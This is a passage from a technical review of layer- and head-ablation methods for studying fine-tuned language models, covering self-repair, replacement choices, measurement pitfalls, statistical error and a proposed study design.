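Suppose an experimenter wants to remove two of four layers, A, B, C and D, with the least damage. Removing A or B alone does 0.1 logits of damage, and removing C or D alone does 0.3. Ranking the layers by these single removals would select A and B. But if A and B each compensate for the other's removal, removing both might do 5 logits of damage, compared with 0.6 for removing C and D.

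Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured one name-copying head in GPT-2 small in two ways, which resemble the omit and keep tests. Removing the head's information from a normal run lowered the correct name's margin by 0.29 logits. Restoring it in a run on a prompt with different names raised the margin by 2.58 logits. The head ranked 12th of 144 on the first measure and 1st on the second.

A larger removal can do less damage than a smaller one. In the same model, replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the margin by 4.75 logits, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the margin by 1.44 logits when the circuit was intact but lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was gone, so neither figure alone describes their effect.

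One remedy is to remove the known parts first and then measure the others again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this on the same circuit, where removing the three main name-copying heads together reduced the 2.57-logit margin by only 0.28. It then ranked the remaining 141 heads by how much the effect of removing each had grown. This ranking placed a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when the experimenters first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method depends on starting with the right parts. The paper also proves that a completely idle backup can give the same result as an irrelevant part in every measurement of single parts in the intact model.

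Another remedy is to stop later parts from responding. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) held selected later heads at their original values during a removal. Holding every later part fixed leaves only the direct effect and any rescaling. Under ordinary removal, GPT-2's backup name-copying heads seemed more important than the main ones (0.74 against 0.14). Averaging over many sets of removed and fixed heads reversed the order (0.60 for the backups against 1.16 for the main heads).

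Accounting for interactions did not always improve the results much. Vaidyanathan and colleagues built a method that learns which sets of heads to remove, and tested it on 15 combinations of model and task. With one configuration per model, it averaged 0.65 on their measure of how much damage a small selected set does, compared with 0.64 for ranking heads by single removals. Holding all later heads fixed made the selected sets worse in GPT-2 and Llama. A ranking based on single removals can be useful overall even if it is badly wrong about a particular head.

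### How many combinations there are

A model with L layers has 2^L possible sets of layers to remove, counting the empty set, but only L(L + 1)/2 spans and L(L − 1)/2 pairs.

| Layers | Pairs | Spans | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66 | 78 | 4,096 |
| 32 | 496 | 528 | 4.3 billion |
| 80 | 3,160 | 3,240 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

At one second per test, testing every span of consecutive layers in a 32-layer model would take about nine minutes, while testing every possible set of layers would take about 136 years. Pairwise methods avoid most of this work by measuring the damage from removing single layers and pairs, then using those measurements to estimate the damage from removing larger sets.

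Jansen, Rausch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization*, turned the choice of layers into a problem from physics. Most of them work at Multiverse Computing, a company that compresses language models. In an Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets, each unit has two possible states and the total energy depends on pairs of units. Here the units are layers, x is 1 for a removed layer and 0 for a kept one, and the energy estimates the damage:

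energy = Σᵢ Hᵢᵢxᵢ + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ Hᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ.

Hᵢᵢ estimates how much removing layer i alone would raise the loss, and Hᵢⱼ adjusts for removing i and j together. To estimate these, Jansen and colleagues calculated how sensitive the loss on each of 2,048 texts was to slightly weakening each layer. Hᵢⱼ is the product of the sensitivities of layers i and j, averaged across the texts. Calculating an energy is much faster than running a shortened model, so they could check all 5.59 billion ways of removing 12 layers from a 40-layer model in about 3.5 hours. For larger problems, they used a search that isn't guaranteed to find the best set of layers to remove.

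Jansen's method did best when it removed half of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. Without retraining, the shortened model scored 76.9% on MMLU, compared with 54.0% for ShortGPT's method, which scores each layer separately. With 24 or fewer layers removed, ShortGPT's method did as well or slightly better on MMLU. Of the 40 layers that Jansen's method removed, 37 formed a single run at the top of the model (layers 43–79), while ShortGPT's method removed layers 37–76. Much of the difference in scores at 40 layers could therefore come from where the run lies rather than from interactions between layers.

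In another of their experiments, the effects were close to additive. NVIDIA's 52-layer Nemotron 3 Nano solved 89.3% of the problems in the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Jansen and colleagues removed some of its feed-forward layers:

| Layers removed | AIME 2025 score |
|---|---|
| 8 and 45 | 86.3% |
| 8 and 38 | 63.3% |
| 38 and 45 | 61.1% |
| 8, 38 and 45 | 62.0% |
| 8 and 10 | 44.7% |

If the losses add, the results for the three pairs among layers 8, 38 and 45 imply separate losses of about 0.4, 25.6 and 2.6 points. Removing all three layers should then lose 28.6 points, and it actually lost 27.3. Ranking single removals would probably have worked for these layers. Removing layers 8 and 10, the pair with the lowest estimated energy, did far more damage than removing 8 and 45, so the estimated energy predicted the results of this test poorly.

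A more basic limitation is that the method can't detect idle backups. An idle backup adds nothing to the intact model's answer, so weakening it slightly doesn't affect the loss. Its sensitivity is therefore zero, and so is every Hᵢⱼ that includes it. The estimated interaction shows whether the loss is sensitive to two layers on the same texts and in the same direction, not whether one layer can replace the other. Actually removing each pair of layers would reveal a two-layer backup, but not the toy model's three backup copies.

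### What contiguous spans miss

As in the BERT heatmap, any span that includes two distant layers also includes everything between them. If layers 5 and 25 of a 32-layer model can each compensate for the other's removal, the shortest span whose removal destroys the behaviour has 21 layers. The result would look the same if each of those 21 layers contributed a small share of the behaviour.

Distant backups may be uncommon. In McGrath's example, the compensating layer was two layers above the removed one. When Su and colleagues deleted pairs of layers, the interaction between the two deletions was close to zero if the layers were more than about ten apart. But they measured the loss on general text, where a backup for one rare fine-tuned behaviour would have little effect.

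An experimenter can search for distant backups without testing every set of layers. In a 32-layer model, reverting each pair of layers takes 496 runs. Reverting each pair of separate spans of consecutive layers takes 40,920 runs, or about 11 hours at one second each, and can also find backups that occupy several neighbouring layers. Grouping the layers reduces the number of runs further. Testing every combination of the six layer ranges in Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles would have taken 64 runs per oracle.

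Removing random sets of parts is another way to look for compensation. In an appendix to *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues score a part by comparing the average damage from random sets that include it with the average damage from sets of the same size that don't. The sizes have to match because removing a larger set usually does more damage, whatever it contains. The method could be extended to pairs. If each run reverts a random half of the 32 layers, about a quarter of the runs revert both layer 5 and layer 25. If those runs lose much more of the behaviour than runs that revert only one of the two, the layers may be backups for each other. Reverting only that pair would test this directly.

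## Errors that removal experiments can introduce

Self-repair can make an important layer look dispensable. The removal itself can also damage the model, which makes the removed layer look more important than it is. Other errors are unrelated to how the model works, such as those caused by using too few test questions.

### Damage from unfamiliar states

When an experimenter removes part of a model, later layers receive states that they never received in training. They may handle those states badly, so performance can drop even if the removed part did nothing useful.

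Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of the state (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc, although each coordinate is within the normal range. A partly reverted model can combine base and fine-tuned outputs in the same way. Grant and colleagues found that three common interventions moved states away from their natural range. They consider this harmless if the difference does not affect later layers, but harmful if the new state activates a pathway that the model does not normally use. Such a pathway can even produce the result the experimenter expected.

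Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found signs of such damage in GPT-2 small. The heads that copy the right name normally give it 0.58 of their attention. When they added random noise to a key word's embedding, these heads split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). When they instead replaced the word with the other name, the heads attended normally to the name that was now correct. Restoring an earlier group of heads recovered all of the original preference for the right name after the replacement, but only about half of it after the noise. The noise had therefore disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information.

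### Choosing a replacement

The value an experimenter substitutes for a layer's output affects both how unfamiliar the resulting state is and what the experiment measures. Let A(x) be a fine-tuned layer's output for input x, simplified here to a single number. Suppose the base layer outputs 5 for one prompt and 7 for another, and fine-tuning adds 3 to both.

| Replacement | Formula | First prompt | Second prompt |
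|---|---|---|---|
| None | A(x) | 8 | 10 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | E[A(X′)] | 9 | 9 |
| Resampled | A(X′) | 10 | 8 |
| Optimal constant | argminₐ E[L(Mₐ(X), M(X))] | 9 | 9 |
| Base weights | A_base(x) | 5 | 7 |

E is an average over inputs, and X′ is a randomly chosen input (here, the other prompt). M is the intact model, Mₐ is the same model with the layer's output fixed at a, and L measures how much their predictions differ. If L is the squared error in this one number, the optimal constant here is 9. In a real model, the experimenter has to search for the optimal constant.

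Restoring the layer's base weights is the only method that removes exactly the 3 that fine-tuning added. Zeroing the layer's output also removes the base layer's contribution. Replacing the output with its mean, a resampled output or the optimal constant keeps the added 3 on average, but erases or scrambles the difference between the prompts, which the base model already computed. Restoring base weights is therefore the best choice for studying fine-tuned behaviour, which is why Perlman and colleagues used it.

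The optimal constant is more useful for measuring how much information a part carries. Li and Janson prove that it does no more damage than any other replacement that ignores the input. For the median part in GPT-2 small, it did 17.7% as much damage as resampling. They also ranked the parts by a more careful test, which replaces each part's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The optimal constant's ranking had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from this test, compared with about 0.83 for the mean and for resampling, and 0.590 for zeroing. Zeroing can therefore change which parts look important, as well as how important they look.

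The choice of what to substitute for a removed component's output does not always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) removed attention heads from a model that was doing off-by-one addition, in which 1 + 1 = 3. The model returned to ordinary addition every time, whether the substitute was zero, an average or a value tailored to each example.

Reverting part of a fine-tuned model to its base weights can cause damage, because the remaining updates were trained alongside the missing ones. A score below the base model's is a warning sign of this. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, the model without its MLP updates did worse than the base model on one of three benchmarks, so the remaining attention updates may have lowered the score when used alone.

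### Removing the wrong thing

An experiment may not remove what the experimenter intended. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code for removing attention heads. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer. It places their outputs side by side and multiplies the result by a matrix that mixes them. The code zeroed one twelfth of the entries after this multiplication, which removed a slice of every head's contribution instead of one whole head. Huang compared this code with a correct version on a task that involved repeating a sequence of words. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

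Reverting the weights of single heads carries a similar risk. In some models, several heads share key and value matrices, so reverting these matrices for one head also changes the others. For this reason, Sun and colleagues copied only each head's query and output weights.

A removal can also leave part of the adaptation in place, such as the retrained embeddings and classifiers in the adapter studies or the MLP updates in RankLLaMA. An experimenter can check for this by switching off every update under study and comparing the model's predictions with the base model's. If they differ, the difference comes from other trained parts, and the right baseline for keep gains is the model with those updates switched off rather than the base model.

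Removing a direction from the residual stream raises another version of the problem. Researchers often find the direction with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some quantity from the model's states. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed the probe's direction and trained a new probe on the altered states. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case, so the information was still there, and the drop in task performance, whether large or negligible, could not show whether the model needed it. Jiang then kept removing directions that a probe could use and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. Some representations that had seemed irrelevant turned out to account for most of the task performance.

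The opposite error is to remove too much. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) describes sequence-labelling models, some of which normalise their states using statistics from the whole sequence. Information can pass between items through those statistics, and removing a component can cut off this path too. In such models, the loss from removing a component and the loss from retraining without it differed by roughly a factor of ten. An experimenter who relied on removal alone would attribute the effect of cutting the shared path to the component itself.

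 An experimenter who relied on removal alone would blame the component for the loss of the shared path.

### What each measure misses

Accuracy can fail to show the damage done by removing a layer. It cannot fall if it is already at its minimum, and when it is near its maximum, a removal can make the right answer less probable without changing the model's answers. In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on simple addition and 99.5% on repeating words. The average log probability of the right answer was −7.44 for addition and −0.83 for repetition, so that measure could still rise or fall on both tasks.

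Perplexity exaggerates large losses because it is the exponential of the average loss. A rise in perplexity from 20 to 45, for example, is an increase in average loss of ln(45/20) = 0.81 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). Reporting the loss itself avoids this exaggeration.

Measuring probability can miss parts that work against a behaviour. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the right name. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 before they restored any heads, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Measuring probability missed one of the two heads, while measuring the difference between the two names' logits found both. Keep tests have the same weakness because they start from a base model that may almost never show the adapted behaviour, so an update that suppresses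 the behaviour can barely reduce it.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference is also flawed, because it can improve when an intervention merely breaks the model. Suppose the base model gives its usual answer a log probability of −0.1 and the fine-tuned answer −8, and a damaging transplant changes these to −5 and −9. The difference moves from −7.9 to −4 in favour of the fine-tuned answer, even though that answer has become less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer separately and using several measures, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

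An overall score can also stay nearly level while many answers change. If a removal spoils 8 answers out of 100 and corrects 7 others, accuracy falls by only one point although 15 answers have changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls these changes flips and found that they correlate well with KL divergence in compressed models. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that the share of flips roughly equals total variation, another measure of distance between predictions. Flips and distances measure how much a removal changed the model, but not whether the change was in the fine-tuned behaviour.

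### Too few test questions

Perlman and colleagues tested layers and windows on 50 queries. If scores vary between queries with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an assumed figure), the standard error of the average is

0.3 / √50 ≈ 0.04.

The 95% confidence interval then extends about 0.08 on either side of the average. The gains of over 0.4 from keeping the best windows are far too large to be sampling error, but sampling error could easily produce a difference of 0.05 between two neighbouring windows.

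Comparing two versions of a model on the same queries gives a more precise result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ SE_A SE_B),

where ρ is the correlation between the two versions' scores on individual queries. Reverting one layer leaves many answers unchanged, so ρ should be high. The table continues the example, and its last column shows how many queries would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02.

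| Correlation | Standard error with 50 queries | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 3,530 |
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 1,760 |
| 0.9 | 0.019 | 350 |

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Repeated answers to one question are not independent either. The study of risky financial advice collected 400 answers from each model, but to only eight questions, so it gives little evidence about how the model would answer other questions.

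### Choosing and judging layers on the same data

An experimenter who picks the layer with the highest score and reports that same score will tend to overstate the layer's importance. If 32 layers are equally important and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.04, the highest score will be about 0.08 too high on average. The study that dropped LoRA updates above a boundary may have made this error on GSM8K, if its validation and test problems overlapped.

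Testing many parts also produces false positives. If none of RankLLaMA's 1,024 attention heads mattered, a test with a 5% error rate would pick out about 51. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for the number of comparisons, the standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The 2025 paper reports a similar result from a BERT model with random weights, whose internal states appeared to contain information about whether film reviews were positive.

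A ranking of layers by importance may also be unreliable, because the differences between neighbouring layers may not be statistically significant. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction.

Researchers can avoid this error by choosing the layers on one set of questions and measuring their effects on another. Huang chose five heads using 100 examples and tested them on 100 others. Removing a chosen head lowered the log probability of the right answer by an average of 0.412. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen heads. The comparison with heads from the same layers matters because four of the five chosen heads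 were in the first two layers, where removing almost anything might do more damage.

### One training run, one model, one task

Testing a trained model on more questions reduces the uncertainty about that model, but does not show what another training run would produce. In Zhou's experiment with invented codes, a measure of dependence between early and late layers had the opposite sign in one of the three Llama runs, so a study with only one run could have reported either sign.

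Results can also differ between closely related models. Huang tested whether the chosen heads mattered more for repeating words than for addition. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, they clearly did (p = 0.001). In GPT-2 small, the evidence was weak (p = 0.078), and weaker still in a larger test that Huang had committed to in advance (p = 0.274).

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that an explanation of how training changed a model should still hold when researchers reword the prompts or use different checkpoints. In the version of RankLLaMA trained on whole documents, the broad claim about the middle of the model still held, but the boundaries of the important region shifted by a few layers.

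### Mistaking general damage for loss of the behaviour

A removal that makes a model worse at everything will also weaken its adapted behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show how easily an experimenter could misread this. For each of six tasks, they found the attention heads and MLPs that seemed most important in five models. They then measured

necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the chosen set) / intact accuracy.

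Removing most of the chosen sets did more damage than removing random sets of the same size and mix of heads and MLPs. But removing the set chosen for one task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing a set chosen for another. The sets overlapped heavily. In one Llama model, 17 parts appeared in the sets for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs.

A random control therefore shows that the chosen parts matter more than most others, but not that they matter specifically for this task. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points. A second method of choosing heads and MLPs gave a gap of 5.4 points, so the lack of specificity depends partly on the selection method. Whole layers are coarser than any of these units, so experiments that remove them have an even greater need for a check for general damage.

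The best way to check for general damage is to test an ability that the base model already had. Suppose a model fine-tuned to answer in JSON stops doing so when an experimenter reverts six layers. If it still gives correct answers in plain sentences, it has lost only the format. If it gives nonsense, the removal has damaged the model and shows little about where the format is computed. The model must score high enough on the control task before the removal for a drop to be visible, and raw drops in score on two tasks are hard to compare if one task is much harder than the other.

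Ciaperoni and colleagues also recommend placebo controls, which separate the effect of a particular kind of training from changes that any further training would cause. For a LoRA, the placebo could be a second LoRA trained with the same settings on unrelated text. If undoing its updates in the same layers damages the model's general abilities just as much, that damage is largely unrelated to the behaviour under study.

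### A specification for a sound study

A study of a 32-layer model fine-tuned with LoRA could avoid most of these errors with the following design:

1. Train at least three copies with different random seeds, and a placebo copy on unrelated text. Check that switching off all the updates in each copy reproduces the base model's predictions.
2. Divide several hundred test questions into two sets. Choose layers on one, then report their effects on the other, with standard errors for paired differences.
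3. Run the omit test and the keep test on every layer, which takes 64 runs per copy. Then divide the layers into eight groups of four and test all 256 combinations of groups.
4. Compare each important set of layers with others of the same size. If two groups seem important together, the 256 combinations already include the other 27 pairs. Add random sets of single layers, since a group of neighbours may do unusual damage.
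5. Use two measures of the behaviour: the difference in log probability between the fine-tuned and base models' answers, with both values reported, and the success rate on complete written answers.
6. In every run, also measure an ability that the base model already had and the loss on ordinary text.

Without the random sets, this comes to 320 runs per copy, or 1,280 for four copies. That is feasible, since Perlman and colleagues tested more than 2,000 variants of a 7-billion-parameter model in about 25 hours on one graphics processor. Their model only had to score short passages, though, and generating written answers takes much longer. An experimenter might therefore generate answers only for the sets of layers that stand out in the log probabilities, and their controls.
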